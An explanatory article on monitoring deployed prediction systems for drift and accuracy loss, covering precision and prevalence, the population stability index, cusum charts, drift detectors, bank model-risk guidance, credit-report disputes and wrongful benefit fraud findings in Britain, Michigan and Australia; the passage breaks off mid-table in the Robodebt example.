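# Monitoring deployed AI systems against their test results, and how people harmed by inaccurate outputs can report them

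## Why a tested system can be wrong more often in use

Organisations use AI systems to check benefit claims, estimate patients' risks, decide who gets a loan and answer questions in conversation. Before release, someone tests such a system and records how often its outputs are right, which is called its development-time performance. Once the system is in use, its outputs may be right less often, and its accuracy can keep changing even if the software doesn't. Monitoring after deployment measures the difference between accuracy in testing and accuracy in use. People who receive a wrong output also need a way to report it and have it corrected.

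The provider is the organisation that develops the system or supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. An affected person is anyone who is the subject of an output or of a decision made using it, even if they never use the system. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the loan applicant is an affected person.

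### What a test before release measures

A tester runs the system on past cases whose correct answers (the ground truth) are known and counts how often its outputs match those answers. The result estimates the error rates on further cases from the same source, collected in the same way. It doesn't guarantee similar rates on other cases. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that most AI evaluations before release take place in controlled settings.

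Medical statisticians distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on patients from the population that supplied the development data, from external validation, which tests it on patients from another hospital, country or year. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) reports that performance is generally lower in external validation and that fewer than half of new clinical models undergo it. Alpers and Westphal call the difference between the test setting and the setting of intended use the "validation gap".

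Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that even a good external result reflects only one place and time, because patients and the way clinicians measure things differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays. Its c-statistic, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.78 on images held back for testing. Researchers then compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in traits such as age and pain, and whose X-rays were ordered with similar urgency and taken on similar scanners. The c-statistic fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the original score had come from circumstances such as the type of scanner, so a hospital with different scanners could not rely on it.

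### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs (X), in how common the true outcome (Y) is, or in the relation between X and Y. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines each kind of drift by which probability changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a benefit office that uses a system to detect fraud opens a scheme to self-employed people, whose income goes up and down. The link between a claimant's circumstances and fraud stays the same, but the system now handles many claims of a kind that was rare in its test. If it is less accurate on those claims, its overall error rate rises.

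In prior probability shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes. Stricter identity checks might cut fraud by half, for instance, without changing what fraudulent claims look like.

In concept shift, or concept drift, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), changes because the outcome has a new meaning or new causes. For example, if parliament raises the limit on claimants' savings, a claim that used to break the rules is now correct, even though its inputs are the same.

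The definitions overlap because prior probability shift also changes P(Y|X). When fraud becomes rarer, a claim with a given set of inputs is less likely to be fraudulent. P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within fraudulent and honest claims, stays the same, and so do the system's error rates on each group.

Drift in practice usually combines several changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe the case of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients had become older, which raised the estimates, and the researchers who reported the data thought that better care had made surgeons more willing to operate. The c-statistic, which measures how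 well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed the growing overestimate.

### One fraud flag at two fraud rates

A system that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent might catch 80% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leave 95% of honest claims alone (its specificity), wrongly flagging the other 5%. A claimant or caseworker looking at a flag needs to know what share of flags are right, which statisticians call positive predictive value or precision. That share depends on how common fraud is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the same system's results for 10,000 claims at two fraud rates.

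| | 10% fraud | 2% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 200 |
| – flagged | 800 | 160 |
| – missed | 200 | 40 |
| Honest claims | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 450 | 490 |
| All flags | 1,250 | 650 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 93.5% | 94.7% |

Neither error rate changed. With p for the fraud rate, s for sensitivity and f for the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, the general rule is:

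share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 80 ÷ 5 = 16. When the fraud rate is 10%, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, but when the rate is 2%, it raises them only from 1:49 to 16:49.

Overall accuracy, shown in the last row of the table, can mislead anyone who monitors it. It rises slightly because there are more honest claims and the system handles most of those correctly, but the system's flags become much less reliable. The make-up of the test set can mislead in the same way. If half the claims in the test set were fraudulent, 94% of this system's flags would be right.

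*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect on real data. One detector had an average precision of about 95% on two pools of data, in which 100% and 82% of cases were true. On a third pool, with 10.5% true cases, its precision was 18%. The formula predicted 17.7% from the detector's error rates and that pool's share of true cases. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the population, but the fraud example holds them fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence.

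An honest claimant has the same 5% chance of being flagged at either fraud rate, but a flag is weaker evidence of fraud when fraud is rarer. The share of flagged people who are honest rises from 36% at a 10% fraud rate to 75% at a 2% rate. A caseworker who learned during the trial that about two in three flags are right, and still assumes so, will treat flagged people as probable cheats even though most of them are honest.

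Something similar happened in Britain. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) piloted a model in 16 councils. It scores housing benefit claims by the chance of an unreported change in circumstances. According to DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, 64% of reviews of high-risk claims led to a changed award, against 22% for medium-risk ones. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that in national use the share was 37% in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23. More than 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed. The tool does not use machine learning, but the arithmetic is the same for any method of flagging.

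The percentages alone cannot explain the fall. Unreported changes may have become rarer, the 16 councils may have been unusual, or the national scheme, which marked the 400,000 highest scores, may have set a lower threshold for "high risk" than the pilot did. The department still did not lose money on the scheme, since each pound spent on reviews in 2021-22 saved £2.71. Claimants bore the burden of the wrong flags. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells residents selected for review in 2026/27 that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month. It adds that selection does not imply suspicion. DWP has also asked the council to review only pension-age claims that year, which changes P(X) and makes the pilot figure an even weaker guide.

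### Why the correct answer is late, costly or missing

The deployer can't notice a fall from 64% to 25% without finding out which flags were right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes ground truth (the correct answers needed for this check) as delayed, missing, selectively observed or changed by corrective action once a system is in use.

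In the housing benefit scheme, DWP paid councils £21.43 per review, for 57 minutes of work, and planned up to 200,000 reviews in half a year, which would cost about £4.3 million. These reviews covered only high-scoring claims. Measuring how much fraud a system misses requires reviewing unflagged claims. In the worked example at 2% fraud, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent. Finding ten of them by random checks would take about 2,340 reviews, or £50,000 at DWP's rate.

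A completed review may not show whether a flag was correct either. DWP's *Appendix A*, a list of answers to councils' questions, allowed a council to count a review as successful if the claimant did not reply and then lost the benefit. Some of those claimants may have been entitled to the full benefit, so the recorded share of correct flags can be too high. In medicine, if a warning leads doctors to prevent the predicted event, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards.

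An alarm for declining performance can fail to go off if the true outcomes needed to check the system's predictions arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm set to go off when precision fell more than 5% below its baseline, the recorded figure used for later comparison. When true outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after performance began to decline. When they were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for the mental-health outcomes in the simulation, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

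Organisations therefore also watch things they can see at once, such as the inputs and the number of flags. In the worked example, flags fall from 12.5% of claims to 6.5%, which is enough to calculate the new fraud rate, provided the two error rates still hold: (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 2%. González and colleagues tested corrections of this type. They work well under pure prior probability shift, but no method in the study withstood every kind of shift, and the condition the corrections depend on is hard to check. For example, a change to the savings limit could make many flags wrong without changing the inputs or the number of flags. Monitoring inputs can also produce false alarms, because inputs can drift without any loss of performance.

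An affected person sometimes already has the missing answer. A claimant may know that she reported her new job in March, or that the second income on her file belongs to someone with the same name. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such reports can uncover failures nobody thought to test for, because people know their own circumstances. They also accept that one bad experience alone does not establish a fault in the system. Reports are also a biased sample, because people wrongly flagged for fraud have a reason to write in and fraudsters the system missed do not.

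### Where a report goes and what must follow

A feedback channel is any way for a user or affected person to tell a responsible body that an output was wrong or harmful. Channels differ in who receives the report and what the recipient must then do.

| Channel | Who receives it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The provider or deployer | Usually nothing; the recipient may use it or ignore it |
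| Appeal | The deployer, or a body that can overrule it | Someone reviews the particular decision and changes it if it is wrong |
| Complaint to an authority | A regulator or similar public body | The authority considers whether the organisation broke a rule; the decision itself may stand |
| Incident report | For a serious incident, the authority that the law names | The authority assesses the failure and what the organisation is doing about it |

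A serious incident is a failure that causes harm so severe that a law requires someone, usually the provider or deployer, to report it. Anyone may also report an incident to a public database, but doing so creates no duty.

The choice of channel matters to a wrongly flagged claimant because if she comments through a thumbs-down button or a web form and waits for her benefit to resume, she may miss the deadline for an appeal. An appeal can restore her benefit but leave the system unchanged. Even if all 490 wrongly flagged claimants won their individual appeals, the next month's flags would be no better unless somebody counted the results and passed them to the people who run the system. Specialists at workshops that Rao and colleagues held were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour and where to report a security flaw.

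### Deciding in advance what to watch

In an intake risk assessment, reviewers assign a level of risk to a proposed AI use before it is approved. For the fraud flag, they would ask what happens to a person who is wrongly flagged, how quickly the office can undo the flag, and what fraud rate the testers assumed. US and EU rules now require such assessments for some uses.

The answers should lead to monitoring controls, each of which is a set measurement with an owner, a frequency, a threshold and an action to take when the threshold is crossed. For example, the head of benefit reviews has staff check 100 randomly chosen flags each month. If fewer than 50 are right, the office stops sending letters based on a flag alone until it has found the cause. The threshold has to allow for chance. When the true share of correct flags is 64%, a sample of 100 will often contain anywhere from 55 to 73 correct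 ones, so a threshold of 60 would set off false alarms every few months. With a threshold of 50, false alarms are rare, and a fall to 25% would still show up in the first sample.

Each part of the definition addresses a known way that monitoring fails. Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that report organisational problems, such as unclear responsibility, and 15 that report problems with thresholds and alerts, including so many alerts that engineers stop reacting. Monitoring is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live use.

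Assessment, measurement and reports should inform one another. The assessment lists the harms to look for and sets the first controls. If it assumed a fraud rate of 10% and the monthly checks suggest 2%, the office should reassess the risk, not just adjust the threshold. Reports can reveal problems that nobody chose to measure. For example, a run of successful appeals from self-employed claimants is a reason to add a control for that group.

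## Credit scoring and early drift detection, 1950s to 2014

Much of today's monitoring practice began in consumer lending, where a wrong prediction costs the lender money. Lenders had to monitor their scorecards, which give loan applicants points for facts such as income and past repayments. The lender approves applicants whose total is above a cut-off. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the best-known American scorecard provider, now called FICO, in 1956.

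By the 1990s, US banks used scorecards for credit cards, mortgages, car loans and small business loans, and regulators had begun to check how well banks maintained them. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists problems that examiners had recently found. Some banks had staff who lacked the training to monitor a scorecard, or computer systems that could not track its results. Others applied scorecards to products or regions that the scorecards had not been developed or tested for.

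### Why lenders could not wait for defaults

A developer builds a scorecard from the records of people who applied two to three years before its launch. After launch, according to the OCC, a lender normally needs another 18 to 24 months to tell whether a newly approved borrower is a good risk. A lender that relied on outcomes alone could approve loans for two years with a scorecard that no longer worked.

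Banks therefore produced two sets of reports. Front-end reports compared current applicants with those in the data used to build the model, and a bank could run them within weeks of launch. Back-end reports compared actual defaults with expected ones once the loans had aged. The OCC wanted large lenders to report at least quarterly, but a small bank might need a year to make enough loans for a valid analysis.

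In the bulletin, the OCC also told banks to measure a scorecard's performance shortly after launch. Without that baseline, a bank can't judge how far and in which direction a later change in the market has moved the results. The OCC recommended that banks keep a dated log of business decisions, which many did not do. If defaults rise six months after a marketing campaign, an analyst can use the log to help work out whether the scorecard has failed or the campaign has brought in different borrowers.

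### The population stability index

The standard front-end measure is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share in the development data. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. With e for a band's development share and a for its current share, the index is a sum over all bands:

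PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose 50% of applicants in the development data had high scores, 30% had medium scores and 20% had low scores, and today the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Score band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.137 |

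The index is about 0.14. Every product is zero or positive, so a gain in one band can't cancel a loss in another. The low band contributes more than the high band because 15 percentage points is a bigger change relative to 20% than to 50%.

Lewis's rule is that a lender needs to do nothing if the index is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the scorecard if it is above 0.25. The lender in the example should investigate.

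These thresholds have little support. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that lenders use them without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss changes. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, sets the threshold for a severe difference at 0.2 instead of 0.25.

A fixed threshold also does not account for the number of applicants. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 applicants in ten equal bands, drawn from an unchanged population. The index reached 0.25 or more by chance in 24% of these samples, but almost never did with 200 applicants. A small lender could therefore rebuild a good scorecard unnecessarily.

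Large lenders have the opposite problem. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten bands each held 10% of applicants, then one falls to 5% and another rises to 15%. The index is 0.055, which counts as stable under Lewis's rule however many applicants there are. Yet with 100,000 applicants and no real change, the index would exceed 0.00017 only one time in 20. The observed value is more than 300 times that, so the change is real, although a lender may still decide it is too small to matter.

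The choice of bands can also determine the result. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example in which the shares of ten bands alternate between 5% and 15%, giving an index of 0.275. If the lender merges neighbouring bands in pairs, each of the five new bands holds its expected 20%, and the index falls to zero.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points in any band, and then test whether the population has shifted by more than that. The level that triggers an alarm depends on the number of applicants and bands. If the shift stays within the tolerance, the expected default rate can't change by more than the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. A bank can weigh this limit against its profits, which it can't do with an index of 0.14. If the three bands in the table default at 2%, 5% and 10%, a five-point tolerance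 limits the change to 0.05 × 17%, or 0.85 percentage points.

### Changed applicants and wrong decisions

The index does not show whether applicants have become safer or riskier. At the default rates just given, the shift in the table raises the expected default rate from 4.5% to 5.7%. If the labels "high" and "low" were swapped, the expected rate would fall by the same 1.2 points, and the index would still be 0.14.

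To find the direction of a shift in scores, analysts look at the facts behind the scores. Slides from an OCC (2006) workshop give an example using the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments. The proportion of borrowers spending less than 5% had fallen from 25.4% to 7.3%, while the proportion spending 12% to 20% had risen from 10.2% to 28.1%. Multiplying the change in each group's proportion by the points the scorecard gives that group showed that the average score had dropped by eight points. On that scorecard the odds of repayment double with every 20 points, so an eight-point drop raises the share of bad loans from about 5% to over 6%.

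Both calculations assume that a given score still indicates the same risk as before, and neither can test that. In an example in the OCC's 1997 bulletin, the development data had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. Later there were 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score had risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. The index would still be zero if applicants' scores were spread across the bands as before. This change in the risk at a given score is called concept drift, and du Pisanie and Visagie say that lenders need other measures to detect it.

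In that example the odds halved at every score, so the scorecard still ranked applicants correctly, and a bank could respond by raising its cut-off score. Ranking can also fail, when the difference in risk between high and low scores narrows. The workshop slides offer no easy fix short of rebuilding the scorecard or substantially adjusting how it converts scores into odds. The 1997 bulletin left the choice to the bank, based on its tolerance for risk, the number of loans it wanted to make, its losses on bad accounts and the price of a new scorecard. Those factors did not include the harm to people whom an outdated scorecard wrongly refused.

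Those people are also missing from the back-end reports. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender never learns that she would have repaid it. The front-end reports count her only as one more person in a low score band. If her score is low because her file contains a stranger's debt, neither report will show the mistake.

### Cumulative sum charts

Once outcomes arrive, an analyst has to decide whether one bad month is chance or the start of a lasting change. Factories faced the same question about their machines. Their usual control chart raised an alarm when a single reading strayed too far from the average, which works for large, sudden faults. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (cusum) chart in 1954 to detect small, persistent faults. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control, it keeps a running total of deviations, so it uses evidence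 from past readings that the older chart ignores.

To look for a rise, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Find the mean and standard deviation of the readings while everything works normally.
2. Express each new reading as y, its distance above or below that mean in standard deviations.
3. Add y to the running total and subtract an allowance, k, which is half the size of the shift worth catching. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
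4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h.

The rule for the total C is C(new) = max(0, C(old) + y − k). A second total is used to detect falls in the same way. Subtracting the allowance k keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. The total resets to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long run of good readings can't hide a later decline.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the true mean is about 56.5. The chapter uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

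| Reading | Value | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. A chart that compares each reading separately with the usual limit of three standard deviations raises no alarm, because no reading reaches 65.

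A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. With h = 5, the chart takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and a false alarm occurs once in 465 readings. With h = 4, the delay falls to about 8.4 readings, but false alarms come about every 168. The chapter compares several charts on both counts:

| Chart | Readings per false alarm | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 3 |
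|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 370 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
| Cusum, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Cusum, h = 5, head start | 430 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

The head start in the last row means the total starts at half the limit instead of zero. Engineers use it just after a repair, when they have reason to doubt that the repair worked. It would suit a scorecard that a lender has just adjusted.

The practical effect of these figures depends on how often readings arrive and how many charts are running. For a lender that plots a default rate once a month, 10.4 readings take most of a year, on top of the 18 to 24 months it takes for loans to go bad. A bank that ran 100 charts with daily readings would get a false alarm about every five days.

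### Detectors that watch a stream of errors

In the 2000s computer scientists applied similar reasoning to models that learn from a stream of cases. Their drift detectors receive a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, tracks a model's error rate p since it started and the standard error s, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) after n cases. If the distribution of the data doesn't change, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off. DDM records the values of p and s when their sum is lowest, p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. It stores new cases starting at the warning and trains a new model on them if drift follows.

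Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases. Then s is 0.95 percentage points, and DDM signals drift when p + s reaches 12.8%. If the error rate on new cases doubles to 20%, p + s reaches that level after about 240 more cases. If the model had handled 10,000 cases before the change, detecting the same doubling would take about 640 cases, because p is an average since launch and the earlier cases would carry more weight in it.

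ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), from 2007, avoids this by forgetting. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. In the method's basic form, with n₀ older and n₁ newer results and n in all, the averages must differ by more than

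√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ÷ 2 )

where δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For 1,000 results on each side and δ = 5%, the difference must exceed 11 percentage points. The guarantee against false alarms therefore makes the basic test slow to notice modest declines, and a version that takes the variance of the results into account is more sensitive. Later researchers also tried to cut the amount of computation. Pears and Sakthithasan report that their detector, which works from a random sample of past results, needed far less of it than ADWIN and raised fewer false alarms, while finding true changes about as well.

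DDM and ADWIN both need the correct answer for every case soon after the prediction. A spam filter can get those answers from its users, but a lender would get them two years after making the loans, and only for applicants it approved.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008, Google Flu Trends used counts of flu-related searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official figures for this share, usually about two weeks later, so anyone could soon check Google's estimates against them.

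*Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) describes such a comparison, which Lazer carried out with colleagues. They found that the tool had drifted further and further from the CDC's figures. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50% too high at times in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure at one point in the next. The tool's average error was 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the CDC's own older figures. When the researchers combined the two sources and corrected for Google's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

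Part of the problem arose during development. Google's engineers had chosen from 50 million search terms those that best matched just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because they, like flu, are more common in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google revised it that year.

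The later errors probably had another cause. Lazer points out that Google assumed a constant relationship between flu searches and flu, even as the search engine changed. In 2011 Google began to suggest related search terms, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes could lead more people to search for flu even if no more people were ill. Google never published the 45 terms it used, so this explanation is inferred from the kinds of searches that correlated with the errors. If it is right, changes to the search engine caused concept drift in a predictor that another part of the company was running.

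The data needed to detect the problem were public all along. One week's error helped predict the next, and a cusum chart adds up small, persistent deviations such as these 100 overestimates in 108 weeks. Yet the 2009 version ran with little change until Google announced revisions in October 2013.

### US bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

Bank regulators tried to ensure that banks would monitor their models and act on what they found. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 and issued jointly with the OCC, covered every quantitative model a bank used, from scorecards to the valuation of investments. Banks were expected to monitor their models continually to establish whether changes in products, clients or markets meant that a model needed adjusting or replacing. They were also expected to compare each model's outputs with what actually happened, which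 the guidance called outcomes analysis. If results kept falling outside limits the bank had set in advance, the bank was to adjust or rebuild the model.

SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model's success and enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to check a model more extensively if it drove major business decisions and its failure would badly hurt the bank, but they were to review every model at least once a year.

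On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The full text of the new guidance, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and effective challenge but is less demanding in several respects.

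| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Minor models | Less extensive checks | May only need identifying and monitoring |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

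Under the new guidance, a model's importance ("materiality") depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Its principles apply to other forms of AI, such as machine-learning credit models, but not to chatbots that answer customers. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

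Both versions exist to protect banks. The 2026 text defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a scorecard that wrongly refuses a small group of good customers may cost a large bank almost nothing. US law provides a separate route for the people refused.

### The right to dispute a credit report

Lenders get much of the information used in a credit score from credit reporting agencies, which collect records of people's debts and payments. The three national agencies are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, testified to the US Senate that the notice must also tell the person that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any inaccuracies. The FTC said the same applies when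 an employer turns someone down because of a report.

A dispute to an agency sets several deadlines running:

- Within five business days, the agency must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the information.
- Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, the agency must complete a free investigation. It gets up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information during the 30 days.
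- The agency must correct or delete any item that it finds to be inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify.
- Within five business days of finishing, it must send the consumer the results in writing.

If the agency leaves the item as it is, the consumer can add a short statement of her side to the file. She can also ask the agency to send a corrected report to lenders that recently received the old one.

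The rule on unverifiable items helps the consumer because she does not have to prove that a debt isn't hers if the company that reported it can't confirm it. But a dispute corrects only the record and leaves the refusal in place, so she usually has to apply again. It also doesn't test the scorecard, which may have processed the wrong information exactly as its developers intended.

### How many reports are wrong

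Complaints alone can't show how common errors in credit reports are, since most people never check their reports. Congress therefore ordered the FTC to measure the errors. For the main study, which the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012, trained associates helped 1,001 volunteers review their reports from the three national credit bureaus and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit score. The FTC sent the reports with potential errors to FICO to calculate new scores. It also compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

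| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had a report changed after the dispute process | 21% |
| Had their score change as a result | 13% |
| Had errors that could mean worse terms for loans or insurance | 5% |

Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy* gives the first three figures, and Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* gives the last. About four in five of the people who found a potentially important error got at least one change to their credit reports.

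The 5% figure is the better guide to a person's risk, because most people have three reports and a lender may use any of them. Only 2.2% of the individual reports had an error serious enough to change the price of credit, so a supporter of the industry can call 97.8% of reports materially accurate.

The study's measure of accuracy was not fully reliable, because an agency may delete a correct item if the lender fails to verify it, or keep a wrong one if the lender repeats its mistake. The participants were volunteers and could only report errors they recognised.

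The FTC later went back to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 believed that at least one disputed item was still wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken about their own records, but the result suggests that a completed investigation often fails to settle the matter for the person who asked for it.

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which runs a public database of complaints, ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputes. The bureau found that Equifax had ignored documents consumers sent in and had let deleted errors reappear on reports. The same month it sued Experian, alleging that the company conducted sham investigations and accepted lenders' answers too readily. Experian rejected the allegations. These cases concern particular practices at two credit agencies and don't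 establish how often disputes fail overall, but they show that an agency can meet the 30-day deadline without properly considering the consumer's evidence.

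## Automated benefit decisions and the first official risk assessments, 2013 to 2020

A benefit office that wrongly demands repayment takes in money, so its accounts do not reveal the mistake or give it a reason to investigate, as a lender's losses would if it misjudged its borrowers. In the 2010s, officials in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each relied on a system that led them to wrongly accuse thousands of people, and they kept using it after people began to object. In the same decade, Canada drew up national rules for automated decisions, which require departments to complete a scored risk assessment before launching a system.

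### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and could then issue a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, reports that the design left out human oversight.

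Many false findings came from averaging wages. Unemployment benefit depends on what a person earned each week, but the agency often had only a total for the quarter, which it spread evenly over the 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefit for the other eight, the average would be $500 a week. He would appear to have hidden $4,000 of wages in weeks when he truthfully reported none.

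The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. The main counts of its errors came later:

| Who counted | Cases examined | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State auditor, February 2016 | Findings that claimants had appealed | 92% |
| The agency, reported December 2016 | About 22,000 of 53,633 flagged cases | 93% |
| The agency, May 2017 | 14,454 of a further 28,000 cases | 47.5% |

*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) gives the auditor's figure, and *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) gives the 93%. The agency's final figures, which cover more cases than the 2016 count, help explain the gap between 93% and 47.5%. The computer alone made about 40,000 findings, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong, which is roughly half the computer's error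 rate but still very high.

Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have hidden earnings that the state could no longer prove. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals to wage averaging, a practice the US Department of Labor had disallowed. Reviewers reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

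A trial before launch on a few hundred old cases that experienced staff had already decided would probably have exposed a fault this common. Correcting it afterwards took years. In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

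### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the same shortcut to a whole year. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpayments from as far back as the 2010-11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry. The department compared the annual income in a recipient's tax record with the income she had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and she did not supply payslips or other evidence, it assumed she had earned the same amount in each of the year's 26 fortnights. By law, her benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

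Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. (The real rules had more steps.) A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the other 13. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
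|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
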